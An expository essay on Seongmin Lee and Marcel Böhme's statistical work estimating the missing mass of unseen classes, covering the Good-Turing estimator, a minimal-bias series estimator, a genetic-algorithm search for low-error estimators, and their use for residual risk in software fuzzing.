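# Seongmin Lee and Marcel Böhme on estimating the probability of unseen events

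## The missing mass, the Good-Turing estimate and testing as sampling

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer automatically generates a very large number of inputs, runs the software on each one, and watches for crashes and other errors. Finding a bug proves that the bug exists, but running the fuzzer for a week without finding one proves much less, because the next input might crash the software. How likely is the next input to reveal a bug, given that none of the earlier ones did?

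Seongmin Lee and Marcel Böhme, computer scientists who wrote their main joint paper at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, use statistics to estimate the probability of events that have not yet happened. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme linked software testing to the statistics of sampling. In *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2025), Lee and Böhme worked on the statistics itself, for samples of any kind. In further papers, they and their colleagues apply such estimates to fuzzing.

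### Classes, counts and the missing mass

A sample consists of n observations drawn independently from the same source. Each observation belongs to a class, such as a species of beetle, an English word, a label in a data set, or the path that an input takes through a program's code. Each class has a fixed probability p of appearing in any one draw. Nobody knows these probabilities, or even how many classes there are.

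What the sample provides is counts. The frequency count Φk is the number of classes that occur exactly k times in the sample. Classes that occur exactly once are singletons, so Φ1 is the number of singletons. If three draws give a, b and c, then Φ1 is 3, and Φ2 and Φ3 are zero. The expected value of Φk, its average over all the samples one might have drawn, is

fk = C(n, k) · Σ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

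where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n and the sum runs over all classes.

The missing mass, M0, is the total probability of all the classes that the sample does not contain. It is also the probability that the next draw belongs to a class never seen before. Its complement, 1 − M0, is the sample coverage: the share of the whole population that belongs to classes the sample does contain. (Lee and Böhme word this the wrong way round in one place, as the share belonging to species "not observed". Böhme has it right in the earlier paper.)

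The obvious way to estimate a class's probability is to divide its count by n. For the missing mass this is useless. The observed shares already add up to one, so every unseen class gets probability zero, and the probability that should have gone to the unseen classes has gone to the seen ones instead. The rarest of these gain the most in proportion. Lee and Böhme give the size of the distortion: a class with true probability p, provided it appears at all, has an expected share of

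p / (1 − (1 − p)^n).

If a class appears in a sample of 1,000, its expected share of the sample is almost exactly right when its true probability is one in a hundred. When the true probability is one in a thousand, the expected share is about 0.0016, which is more than 50% too high. At one in 100,000, it is about a hundred times too high, because any class that appears in 1,000 draws has a share of at least 0.001.

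### The Good-Turing estimator

The standard remedy is the Good-Turing estimator, which estimates the missing mass as Φ1/n, the number of singletons divided by the sample size. Suppose a fuzzer has run 1,000 inputs, and five of the paths it found have occurred only once. The estimate is 5/1,000, or 0.005, so the tester can expect to need about 200 more inputs to find the next new path.

Classes seen once help estimate the chance that the next draw belongs to a class never seen. If we set aside one of the n draws at random, it is new relative to the other n − 1 only if its class occurs nowhere else in the sample, which makes it a singleton. Exactly Φ1 of the n draws are singletons, so the probability that the draw we set aside is new relative to the others is Φ1/n. The next draw comes from the same source, so its chance of being new should be about the same.

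Lee (2025), in *Magic of Statistics for Software Testing*, a talk for testers, reaches the same result by comparing averages:

E[Φ1]/n = Σ p (1 − p)^(n−1)

E[M0] = Σ p (1 − p)^n

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term. That factor is close to one for a rare class. It is smaller for a common class, but in a large sample both terms are close to zero, because a common class is very unlikely to occur only once or not at all.

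Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. According to *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, part of the key for the German naval Enigma machine was a trigram, a group of three letters, that operators picked from a printed book. They picked some trigrams more often than others, depending on the trigram's position on the page. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the codebreakers had already seen the current trigram. Good published the analysis in 1953 and, as *Confidence Intervals Using Turing’s Estimator* (2025) notes, gave Turing most of the credit for the idea.

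The textbook also simulates the problem, with 17,576 possible trigrams of very unequal probability. After 2,000 simulated messages, 1,009 different trigrams had appeared, 802 of them only once, which gives an estimate of 0.401 for the missing mass. Of 1,000 further messages, 412 used a trigram that was not among the 1,009. The difference of 0.011 is within the variation expected by chance, which is typically about 0.015 for a share measured on 1,000 messages. The example also shows that a small share of the classes can hold most of the probability, since the 1,009 trigrams were under six per cent of all those possible but accounted for about sixty per cent of the further messages.

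### How accurate the estimate is

The bias of an estimator is its average error over many samples. Its variance measures how widely its values scatter from one sample to the next. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared error and combines the two. The missing mass also changes from sample to sample, so the MSE also depends on the variance of the missing mass and on how it varies together with the estimate. An estimator with low bias can still be far off in nearly every sample.

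The Good-Turing estimate is biased because of the draw set aside in the argument above. Φ1/n is an unbiased estimate of the missing mass after n − 1 draws, an observation Lee and Böhme credit to Juang and Lo (1994). The expected missing mass is slightly larger after n − 1 draws than after n, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. With 100 equally likely classes and 100 draws, the expected missing mass is 0.366 and the expected estimate is 0.370. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) cites a result that the bias is at most 1/n for any distribution.

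The Poisson approximation, a common shortcut, hides this bias. In a sample of fixed size, the counts of different classes depend on one another because they must add up to n, which makes the algebra awkward. The approximation treats the counts as independent, each following a Poisson distribution with mean np, which is equivalent to letting the sample size vary randomly around n. A class then has probability e^(−np) of not appearing and np·e^(−np) of appearing exactly once. The expected number of singletons divided by n and the expected missing mass both equal Σ p·e^(−np), so Good-Turing appears unbiased.

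Favaro and Naulet (2023) point out in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* that treating the counts as independent allows tighter confidence intervals. But when a tester has run exactly n inputs, the sample size is fixed, and this approximation introduces a small bias. Lee and Böhme instead account for the dependence between the counts, which leads them to an exact formula for the expected missing mass.

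In practice the scatter usually matters more than the bias. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, showed that the MSE is about 0.608/n in the worst case. The typical error is the square root of the MSE, so making that worst-case error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many inputs. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, had already given a confidence interval for the missing mass. Painsky (2022), in *Convergence Guarantees for the Good-Turing Estimator*, obtained new guarantees by analysing the worst-case MSE.

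For 1,000 draws, the typical error in the worst case is about 0.025, five times the estimate of 0.005 in the example above. This overstates the error for the example, because the worst case is a population with more equally likely classes than draws. Skorski also gives a formula for the MSE in terms of Φ1 and Φ2, the expected numbers of classes seen once and twice. When both are small compared with n, the typical error is roughly √(Φ1 + 2Φ2)/n. If five paths were seen once and two were seen twice, that is about 0.003, so the true missing mass could easily be 0.002 or 0.008.

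An error of 0.003 is more than half of the estimate here. Favaro and Naulet argue that only the relative error means much for quantities this small, since even an "estimator" that always answers zero has an absolute error that tends to zero as the sample grows. They prove that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every possible distribution, whatever the sample size. Such a guarantee requires assumptions about how the probabilities of the rare classes decrease, and Good-Turing relies on no such assumptions. This is a serious limit for a tester who needs to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion.

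### Testing as the discovery of species

In Böhme's STADS framework ("Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species"), a fuzzer is in much the same position as an ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest. Each test input is an individual insect, and the forest is the set of all inputs the fuzzer can generate. The tester chooses what counts as a species, such as a path, a crash at a certain place in the code, or a program statement, and a monitoring tool identifies the species of each input. Paths fit the definitions above because each input takes exactly one path. But an input executes many statements, so for such cases Böhme uses a variant of the model in which one input can belong to several species.

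Böhme mainly illustrates this with a week-long run of AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a widely used fuzzer, on the image library libjpeg-turbo, using a tool that makes the program crash whenever it mishandles memory. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths and no crash. There were 447 singletons, so the estimated probability that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half at AFL's speed. After 24 hours, AFL had run 124.8 million inputs and there were only 95 singletons, so the estimate had dropped to about 8 in ten million, or one new path every 15 minutes.

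AFL's own display showed a cruder measure, the time since the last new path. It was 18 minutes at the earlier reading and 31 seconds at the later one, which wrongly suggests that new paths had become easier to find. Estimates based on that waiting time also swung by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds. The Good-Turing estimates were more reliable. If the probability of a new path fell exponentially between the two readings, they imply about 170 new paths in those 12 hours, compared with the roughly 150 that AFL found.

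A new path does not necessarily expose a bug, so to answer the tester's question, Böhme splits each path into two classes: inputs that expose an error and inputs that do not. If the fuzzer has found no error, every class seen so far is error-free, and the split leaves the number of singletons unchanged. Any error-exposing classes are still unseen, so the probability that the next input exposes an error is at most the missing mass of these finer classes, whose Good-Turing estimate is still Φ1/n. For libjpeg-turbo after one day, the estimated chance of a first crash on the next input is at most about 8 in ten million.

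In the vocabulary of fuzzing, the chance that the next input reveals a bug not yet found is the residual risk, and the chance that it shows anything new at all is the discovery probability. (Neither is the same as the coverage rate, the expected number of new code elements that the next input reaches.)

The inequality between the two probabilities always holds, but the tester has to estimate the bound, and the estimate can be too low. If every input to a program takes the same path and one input in 10,000 crashes, a run of 1,000 inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of producing no crash. There are then no singletons, so the estimated bound on the risk is zero.

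Where there are plenty of singletons, the estimate errs towards caution instead, because it counts every unseen path as a possible bug. Laplace's rule of succession is much older and uses only the number of trials. After n trials without a failure, it puts the chance of a failure on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). For the first 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, that is about 1.6 in a hundred million. The Good-Turing figure is 447 times higher because there were 447 singletons. Böhme holds that information about paths gives a more accurate estimate of the risk than such rules can. The argument from splitting the paths supports only the weaker claim that the estimate is more cautious.

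The bound also covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the monitoring tool can detect. It assumes that the probabilities of the classes stay the same throughout the run, but in AFL they change. AFL keeps inputs that reached new code and alters them to make further inputs, so some rare paths become more likely during the run. In Böhme's experiments on six programs, this distorted the statistics most in the first hours, and less as new discoveries became rarer.

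## How the seen classes determine the expected missing mass

The Good-Turing estimate is slightly too high on average. Lee and Böhme express this bias exactly in terms of the expected numbers of classes seen twice, three times and so on up to n times, plus one small term that the frequency counts do not capture.

### The exact formula

The derivation starts from the formula for the expected frequency count fk. Dividing it by C(n, k) leaves

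gk(n) = Σ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k).

For a single class, p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) is the probability that it appears in k particular draws, say the first k, and in none of the others.

The expected missing mass after n draws is Σ p (1 − p)^n, which is g1(n + 1). A sample of n draws provides estimates of g1(n), g2(n) and so on, but not of anything at n + 1. One identity connects the two sample sizes:

gk(n + 1) = gk(n) − gm(n + 1), where m = k + 1.

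This holds because each term of gk(n + 1) is the corresponding term of gk(n) multiplied by 1 − p. The product expands to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) minus p^(k+1) (1 − p)^(n−k), and the subtracted part is a term of gm(n + 1).

Applying the identity to g1(n + 1), then to the g2(n + 1) that this produces, and so on, gives

E[M0] = g1(n) − g2(n + 1)

E[M0] = g1(n) − g2(n) + g3(n + 1)

and after n steps

E[M0] = f1/n − f2/C(n, 2) + f3/C(n, 3) − … + (−1)^(n−1) fn + (−1)^n Σ p^(n+1).

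The last term is the remainder. The first term, f1/n, is the average value of the Good-Turing estimate, so all the other terms give its exact bias, which the Poisson approximation omits. Starting the same steps from a higher k gives the expected total probability of the classes seen exactly k times, in terms of the classes seen more than k times.

Lee and Böhme turn the formula into an estimator by replacing each expected count with the count in the sample:

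Φ1/n − Φ2/C(n, 2) + Φ3/C(n, 3) − …

Lee and Böhme call this the minimal-bias estimator, and its bias is equal in magnitude to the remainder. Their conference poster shows a sample of ten draws with three classes seen once, two seen twice and one seen three times. Good-Turing gives 0.3 for this sample. The minimal-bias estimate is 0.3 − 2/45 + 1/120, or about 0.264.

### An example with three classes

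Suppose there are three classes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After two draws the expected missing mass is

0.5 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.40.

The Good-Turing estimate averages 0.62. The second term of the series is the chance that both draws belong to the same class, 0.38, so the two terms give 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The remainder is 0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ = 0.16, which brings the total to the expected missing mass of 0.40. The correction does not help much with so few draws. On average, Good-Turing is 0.22 too high and the minimal-bias estimator is 0.16 too low.

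After ten draws, the expected missing mass is 0.0304. Good-Turing averages 0.0399, nearly a third too high. The remainder has shrunk to 0.0005, so the sum of the series' ten terms averages 0.0299. Almost all of the remainder comes from the most common class, since 0.5^11 is about 0.0005 and 0.3^11 is less than 0.000002.

### What "chiefly" means

The word "chiefly" in the paper's title allows for the remainder, Σ p^(n+1), which is the probability that n + 1 draws all belong to the same class. It is at most the probability of the most common class raised to the power n, so if that class has probability 0.5, the remainder after 100 draws is below 10⁻³⁰. Apart from the remainder, the expected missing mass depends only on f1, f2, … fn. Anyone who knew those numbers exactly could calculate it almost exactly without knowing how many classes there are or how probable each one is.

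But nobody knows those numbers exactly, because they are averages over all possible samples and depend on the unknown probabilities. A tester has one sample and wants its missing mass, which the sample's counts do not determine. In the three-class example, any two draws from different classes give the same counts (Φ1 = 2, Φ2 = 0), yet the missing mass is 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2 depending on which class is absent.

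The minimal-bias estimator also gives strange estimates on single samples. For two draws it is Φ1/2 − Φ2, which equals 1 if the draws differ and −1 if they match. Neither value is a useful estimate of a probability that lies between 0.2 and 0.8 in this example. Only the average, 0.24, is anywhere near right.

### Low bias and high variance

Lee and Böhme say in their abstract that the minimal-bias estimator has an "impractically high variance", but their own comparison with Good-Turing on a population of 100 equally likely classes seems to contradict this. After 100 draws, the two estimators had almost identical MSEs, with a bias of 0.0037 for Good-Turing and 10⁻²⁰⁰ for the minimal-bias estimator. The table gives the results for three sample sizes, along with the expected missing mass, which is 0.99^n for this population.

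| Draws | Expected missing mass | Good-Turing bias | Good-Turing MSE | Minimal-bias MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.3508 × 10⁻³ | 2.3515 × 10⁻³ |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1434 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1445 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3439 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3441 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing Good-Turing's bias makes little difference because the bias is only about one per cent of the expected missing mass at every sample size in the table. The typical error is much larger, at 13 per cent of the expected missing mass after 100 draws and nearly five times the missing mass after 1,000.

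These MSEs measure error against the expected missing mass. Both estimators have larger errors against the actual missing mass, because it varies too and, in this population, tends to be low in samples with many singletons, where the estimates are high. Measured this way, Good-Turing's MSE after 100 draws is 6.05 × 10⁻³, more than twice the figure in the table. The two estimators would still be nearly tied, since their estimates usually differ by only about 0.004.

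The high variance appears in other populations because of the weights 1/C(n, k). For 100 draws, the weight is 1/100 for singletons and 1/4,950 for classes seen twice, and it becomes extremely small for classes seen about 50 times. It then rises again because C(n, k) is symmetric, reaching 1/4,950 for a class seen 98 times, 1/100 for one seen 99 times, and 1 for one seen in all 100 draws. With 100 equally likely classes, no class will come close to filling the sample, so the large weights for high counts don't matter.

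The counts of frequently seen classes affect the minimal-bias estimate a great deal if one class is very common. Suppose one class has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01. In about 37 per cent of samples of 100, every draw belongs to the common class. Then Φ100, the number of classes seen exactly 100 times, is 1, Φ1 to Φ99 are zero, and the minimal-bias estimate of the missing mass is −1. (With 99 draws, all from the common class, it would be +1.) The true missing mass for such a sample is 0.01, and Good-Turing gives zero.

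In this population the minimal-bias estimator is worse even in bias. It is too low by 0.36 on average, whereas Good-Turing is too high by 0.00004. Lee and Böhme argue that their estimator's bias is smaller than Good-Turing's by a factor that grows exponentially with n, for every population except two equally likely classes. But their argument requires the ratio (1 − pmin)/pmax to be greater than one, where pmin and pmax are the smallest and largest class probabilities, and for any two classes that ratio is exactly one. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the minimal-bias estimator's bias stays about 9,800 times as large as Good-Turing's, however long the sampling continues. With three or more classes its bias eventually becomes the smaller one, but if ten classes of probability 0.001 replace the single rare class, this takes about 1,270 draws.

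A fuzzer can easily produce a population like this, for example when a program rejects nearly all inputs at the same early check. None of the fixed distributions in Lee and Böhme's experiments has such a dominant class. The most uneven is a Zipf distribution, in which the second class is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely, and so on. With 100 classes, its most common class has a probability of only about 0.19.

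Lee and Böhme also prove that the variance of the minimal-bias estimator falls exponentially with the sample size if every class has a probability below 0.5. They give an alternative condition for populations with a more common class, but state it differently in the main text and the appendix. Neither condition is necessary when the number of classes is finite. The variance of each weighted count Φk/C(n, k) is at most the number of classes times gk(n), and the term of gk(n) for a class with probability p is at most the nth power of p or of 1 − p, whichever is larger. The estimator's variance therefore always falls exponentially eventually, but the decline can be slow when p is 0.99, because 0.99^100 is still 0.37.

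A simple remedy is to stop the series early. Stopping after s terms leaves an error of Σ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s), with a sign that alternates with s. Each further term multiplies the size of a class's contribution to the error by p/(1 − p), which is 1/99 for a class of probability 0.01 and 99 for a class of probability 0.99. *Finite sample properties of the mean occupancy counts and probabilities* (Decrouez, Grabchak and Paris, 2016) cites a proof by Chao, Lee and Chen (1988) that no further term can increase the bias as long as every class has a probability below 0.5. With 100 draws from the population with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, stopping after two terms leaves a bias of less than one in a million, and the estimate can no longer jump to −1.

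### Who found the formula first

Lee and Böhme's claim to give the "first precise characterization" of the expected missing mass in terms of the sample is hard to reconcile with a 1988 proof about the alternating series that gives their formula. Decrouez and colleagues published the same series in 2016, with the exact remainder after any number of terms. Taking all n terms gives Lee and Böhme's formula for the missing mass, and replacing the expected counts with the observed ones gives their minimal-bias estimator. Decrouez and colleagues attribute the family of estimators to the 1988 paper and also cite a 2007 paper by Zhang and Huang.

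Other statisticians give a similar history. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, the 1988 and 2007 papers independently developed a less biased version of the estimator. Zhang (2013), in *A Multivariate Normal Law for Turing's Formulae*, writes that the 2007 version "essentially eliminated all the bias" of the original.

Ecologists already have the estimator in their software. A manual page on RDocumentation, a site for users of the statistical language R, lists it as the Zhang-Huang estimator of sample coverage and cites both papers. The function described there switches to a different estimator if any class makes up half of the sample or more, which avoids the problem with dominant classes. The *coverage* page in another R package's manual describes the Zhang-Huang estimator as the most accurate of the four it offers.

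So Lee and Böhme's claim to be first does not hold for the missing mass. The exact formula was in print by 2016 at the latest, and the estimator seems to go back to 1988. They cite other work by Chao but none of these three papers, so they may not have known of them. Their theorem also covers the classes seen k times, whereas the series in Decrouez and colleagues covers only the missing mass. They also use the identity between sample sizes differently, to rewrite the expected missing mass in many ways, each of which suggests a different estimator.

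### An application to entropy

Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, use the minimal-bias estimator as one part of an estimate of Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how uncertain the outcome of a draw is. Replacing the probabilities in this formula with the observed shares gives too low a value in a small sample, mostly because it leaves out the unseen classes. In one of their simulations, 1,000 draws from a population of 1,000 classes found only 141. The other 859 had a total probability of just 0.047 but accounted for most of the error in the entropy estimate.

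Their method sorts the classes into three groups: unseen, seen one to three times, and seen more often. They estimate each group's total probability with the minimal-bias estimator, using both the formula for the missing mass and its extension to classes seen k times. (The printed extension has k + 1 in place of k + i, which would make every term of the series use the same count.) They then estimate the entropy within each group. For the unseen classes, they estimate how many there are and treat them all as equally likely.

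Bastos and Montalvão tested the method on four populations of 1,000 classes, with samples of 100 to 5,000 draws and 1,000 simulations for each combination. When there were fewer draws than classes, the method was clearly more accurate than the obvious estimate and two standard corrections, and about as good as two of the best existing methods. They had tuned one of the method's settings on the uniform population, one of the four test populations.

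They point out that low bias can matter more than low variance when an estimate feeds into further calculations, since random errors may cancel out and systematic ones do not. This is a reasonable argument for the minimal-bias estimator, but they report no comparison with Good-Turing in the same role to test it. The choice may have made little difference, since the two estimators were close in Lee and Böhme's test. For future work, they suggest replacing the minimal-bias estimator with a low-MSE estimator found by Lee and Böhme's search method.

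## Searching for an estimator with a smaller error

Removing Good-Turing's bias barely lowers its MSE, so Lee and Böhme also look for estimators with a smaller MSE, even if they are somewhat biased. They get the candidates from the many ways of rewriting the expected missing mass.

### From one formula to many

As before, gi(j) is the sum of p^i (1 − p)^(j−i) over all classes. Lee and Böhme rewrite it with four identities, where m = i + 1 and h = i − 1:

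gi(j) = (1 − δ)·gi(j) + δ·gi(j), for any number δ

gi(j) = gi(j + 1) + gm(j + 1)

gi(j) = gi(j − 1) − gm(j)

gi(j) = gh(j − 1) − gh(j)

The first only splits a term in two. The others are rearrangements of the identity that produced the exact formula. (The paper prints a plus sign in the last one, which should be a minus.)

The search starts from the expected missing mass itself, g1(n + 1). Splitting this term in half and applying the third identity to one of the halves gives an example from the paper:

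E[M0] = ½·g1(n + 1) + ½·g1(n) − ½·g2(n + 1).

To turn this into an estimator, replace each gi(j) with the number of classes seen exactly i times in the first j draws, divided by C(j, i). There is no draw n + 1, so terms with j = n + 1 use the counts from all n draws but still divide by C(n + 1, i). The result is

½·Φ1/(n + 1) + ½·Φ1/n − Φ2/(n(n + 1)).

For the poster's sample of ten draws, this gives 0.268, which is between the minimal-bias estimate of 0.264 and Good-Turing's 0.3.

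Using n draws in place of n + 1 can introduce a large bias, although Lee and Böhme describe the candidates as "nearly unbiased". With δ = −n instead of ½, the same two identities give 2Φ2/(n + 1), which does not depend on the number of singletons. This is close to the Good-Turing estimate of a different quantity, the total probability of the classes seen once. The search can exclude such candidates only by their estimated MSE.

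Terms with j smaller than n cause another problem, because they make the estimate depend on the order of the draws. For example, the expected missing mass also equals g1(n − 1) − g2(n) − g2(n + 1). For the ten draws, the corresponding estimate is 0.141 if the last draw is a singleton, 0.364 if it belongs to a class seen twice, and 0.253 if it belongs to the class seen three times. But the order of independent draws carries no information about the missing mass. Averaging over all possible orders gives 0.264, and by a standard result, the Rao-Blackwell theorem, such averaging never increases the MSE. It also turns any candidate into a weighted sum of the full sample's frequency counts. Lee and Böhme list the use of initial parts of the sample among the advantages of their method, but for independent draws it can only add noise. (*Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*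 (2026) applies the same theorem to Good-Turing itself, for problems where one can calculate the relative probabilities of the classes already seen.)

### The genetic algorithm

In each generation, a genetic algorithm makes random changes to the better candidates in a pool and drops the rest. Lee and Böhme's version produces 40 mutants per generation. To make each one, it takes the best of three random candidates from the previous pool, chooses a random term in that formula, splits it at a random δ, and applies one of the other three identities. The new pool consists of the mutants, the starting formula and the three best candidates from the previous pool. The search runs for 100 to 2,000 generations, and no formula may have more than 20 terms.

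The best formula is the one with the lowest estimated MSE. The MSE is the squared bias plus the variances of the estimate and the missing mass, minus twice the covariance between the estimate and the missing mass. Computing the variance of the estimate requires the covariance of every pair of counts in the formula. A sample of 100 has 5,050 counts, one for each i and j, which make about 12.8 million pairs. The number of pairs grows with the fourth power of the sample size. Quadratic programming, a standard method, would find the best weights, but it requires every pair, so Lee and Böhme consider it impractical for large samples. The genetic algorithm requires only the pairs among the terms of each formula, which has at most 20, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best formula. Most of the 12.8 million pairs involve counts from initial parts of the sample. Using only full-sample counts would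 leave 5,050 pairs for a sample of 100, and quadratic programming might then be practical.

These variances and covariances depend on the unknown class probabilities, so the method first builds an approximate population from the sample. Common classes get their observed shares, and rare ones get Good-Turing estimates. The printed rule reverses these, apparently by mistake, since it would give the most common class a probability of zero. The method estimates the number of unseen classes with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, ((n − 1)/n)·Φ1²/(2Φ2), and divides the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass equally among them. In the ten-draw sample, this gives about two unseen classes with a probability of 0.15 each.

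Lee and Böhme acknowledge that their method is circular, because it uses Good-Turing to judge estimators that are supposed to improve on Good-Turing. The method can still work if the approximate population has the wrong missing mass, as long as it ranks the candidates in roughly the same order as the real one would. But the ranking gets worse when the approximation is poor. The approximation gives all unseen classes the same probability, which suits a population of equally likely classes much better than one with a long tail of increasingly rare ones. If the sample has no singletons, the approximate population has no unseen classes, so the search cannot work.

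### How much the search gains

Lee and Böhme tested the method on six populations of 100 classes, with 100 samples of each size. In "half and half", half of the classes are three times as likely as the other half. The Zipf populations are more uneven, especially Zipf-1. In the Dirichlet populations, the class probabilities are random. The table shows the average MSE of the evolved estimators as a percentage of Good-Turing's. It also shows the success rate, the share of runs in which the evolved estimator had the lower MSE.

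| Population | 50 draws | 100 draws | 200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 72% | 70% | 89% |
| Half and half | 63% | 74% | 90% |
| Zipf-0.5 | 75% | 79% | 88% |
| Zipf-1 | 91% | 88% | 85% |
| Dirichlet-1 | 72% | 79% | 85% |
| Dirichlet-0.5 | 81% | 82% | 85% |
| Average | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Success rate | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The success rate rises with the sample size, but the average reduction in MSE shrinks from 24 per cent to 13, although Lee and Böhme write that the performance difference increases. Zipf-1 is the only distribution for which the reduction grows. It also shows the smallest gains for 50 and 100 draws, which they attribute to a poor approximation of the population.

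With 200 classes, the averages are 80 per cent for 100 draws, 86 for 200 and 92 for 400. These nearly match the figures for 100 classes at the same number of draws, so the gain seems to depend on the number of draws and hardly on the number of classes. One possible reason is that a single split with δ between 0 and 1 changes the starting estimate by only about one part in n, so the search would need more steps to improve the estimator as the sample grows.

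Reducing the MSE by 21 per cent lowers the typical error by about 11 per cent. Good-Turing would achieve the same reduction with roughly a quarter more observations. Evolving an estimator took 57 seconds on average, long enough for AFL to run about 84,000 more inputs at the speed it reached on libjpeg-turbo. The search makes more sense where observations are expensive, as in ecological fieldwork or labelling data by hand.

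The result also depends on luck. Lee and Böhme ran the search 20 times on each of ten samples of 100 draws, five from the uniform population and five from Zipf-1. They conclude that the evolved estimator "consistently outperforms" Good-Turing, although its average MSE was higher than Good-Turing's for one uniform sample (0.0065 versus 0.0060) and no better for one Zipf-1 sample.

Their measure of success has a more serious problem. The MSE in these tests is the error of each evolved formula over all the samples that the population could produce. In practice, someone with a single sample would evolve a formula from it and then apply the formula to the same sample, and the controlled tests do not measure the error of that procedure. The published figures in effect rely on two samples, one to evolve the formula and another to apply it to. Anyone who had two samples could simply count the draws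 in one that belong to classes missing from the other. For 100 equally likely classes and 100 draws, the resulting estimate has an MSE of about 0.0023, compared with 0.0043 for the evolved estimators and 0.0060 for Good-Turing.

It is unknown how much using one sample twice matters here. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, study a related case, in which the sample determines a region and the goal is to estimate the total probability of the unseen classes inside it. They prove that Good-Turing, restricted to that region, can fail because the region depends on the same sample, but that it works well when the choice of region reveals little about the sample. Lee and Böhme have no such guarantee for evolved formulas.

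### Other populations and larger samples

Lee and Böhme call the method distribution-free because it assumes nothing about the population. But each formula it produces is specific to one population, so it can't replace Good-Turing as a general rule. Formulas evolved on the uniform, half-and-half and Zipf-0.5 populations were nearly interchangeable. When Lee and Böhme applied a formula evolved on Zipf-1 to the uniform population, however, its variance was far higher, and a formula evolved on the uniform population performed better more than 95 per cent of the time.

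Reusing a formula on a larger sample from the same population is safer. The identities remain true when every term is multiplied by a further power of 1 − p, so raising every j by the number of extra draws adapts a formula for n draws to the larger sample. Lee and Böhme evolved formulas on 100 draws and adapted them to 200, 500 and 1,000. The adapted formulas had an MSE between 91 and 100 per cent of Good-Turing's, and at 1,000 draws it was at most 5 per cent lower.

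The same search can find an estimator for the total probability of the classes seen k times. In a test on the uniform population, the estimator's MSE for k from 1 to 4 was between about a quarter and a half of Good-Turing's, a much larger reduction than for the missing mass.

Lee and Böhme also tried two real data sets. One gives the population of 104 Australian regions. For 50 draws, the true missing mass was 0.476. The 95 per cent interval was 0.322 to 0.638 for Good-Turing and 0.409 to 0.565 for the evolved estimator, whose MSE was a quarter of Good-Turing's. The average gain was far smaller for every population in the controlled tests, so there is little reason to expect such a large gain elsewhere. The other data set covers 935 characters in Shakespeare's plays, and its results look more typical. The evolved estimator's MSE was 71 per cent of Good-Turing's for 100 draws, 81 per cent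 for 200 and 98 per cent for 500.

### Comparison with other estimators

Lee and Böhme compared the evolved estimator with three other methods in 36 settings, using six populations, each with 100 or 200 classes, and three sample sizes. The evolved estimator had the lowest MSE in 22 settings, but two of the other three methods are designed to estimate something else.

In *Estimating the Unseen*, Valiant and Valiant (2017) estimate roughly how many unseen classes there are at each level of probability, and use this to estimate quantities such as entropy and the number of classes. To get a missing mass from their algorithm, Lee and Böhme subtracted the sum of the algorithm's grid of possible probability values from one. The result isn't an estimate of the missing mass, as Lee and Böhme more or less concede. Its MSE on the uniform population rose from 0.10 to 0.68 as the sample grew from 50 to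 200 draws. Its last place is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

In *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, Wu and Yang (2015) estimate the number of classes. Their method requires a lower limit on the probability of the rarest class, and Lee and Böhme supplied the true value, which nobody would have in practice. Lee and Böhme then took the missing mass to be the share of the estimated classes that the sample lacks, which is correct only if all classes are equally likely. For some Dirichlet populations the MSE was above 1, which is impossible if all estimates are between 0 and 1, so limiting them to that range would have helped. The method did best in four settings, all with half as many draws as classes and only mildly uneven probabilities. Its MSE there was between 44 and 65 per cent of the evolved estimator's.

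The only direct rival is the estimator in Painsky's *Generalized Good-Turing Improves Missing Mass Estimation* (2023). Painsky derives an upper limit on the MSE that holds for every population and chooses the estimator that minimises that limit. The version that Lee and Böhme tested is a weighted sum of the number of classes seen once and the number seen twice. The evolved estimator had the lower MSE in 26 of the 36 settings, and Painsky's had the lower MSE in the other ten. The median difference was small, with Painsky's MSE 10 per cent higher. If the errors are roughly normal, an MSE averaged over 100 samples is uncertain by about 14 per cent, so many of the individual wins could be chance. With 200 classes and 400 draws, the largest samples in the comparison, each method did better on three of the six populations. Painsky's estimator also has a guaranteed limit on its MSE, and its weights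 don't have to be evolved afresh for each sample.

### How much room there is for improvement

Acharya, Bao and colleagues showed that for large samples of size n, no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below about 0.570/n. The Good-Turing estimator's is 0.608/n, so the best possible estimator could reduce this error by only about 6 per cent. Larger gains have to come from fitting the estimator to the particular population, as Lee and Böhme try to do.

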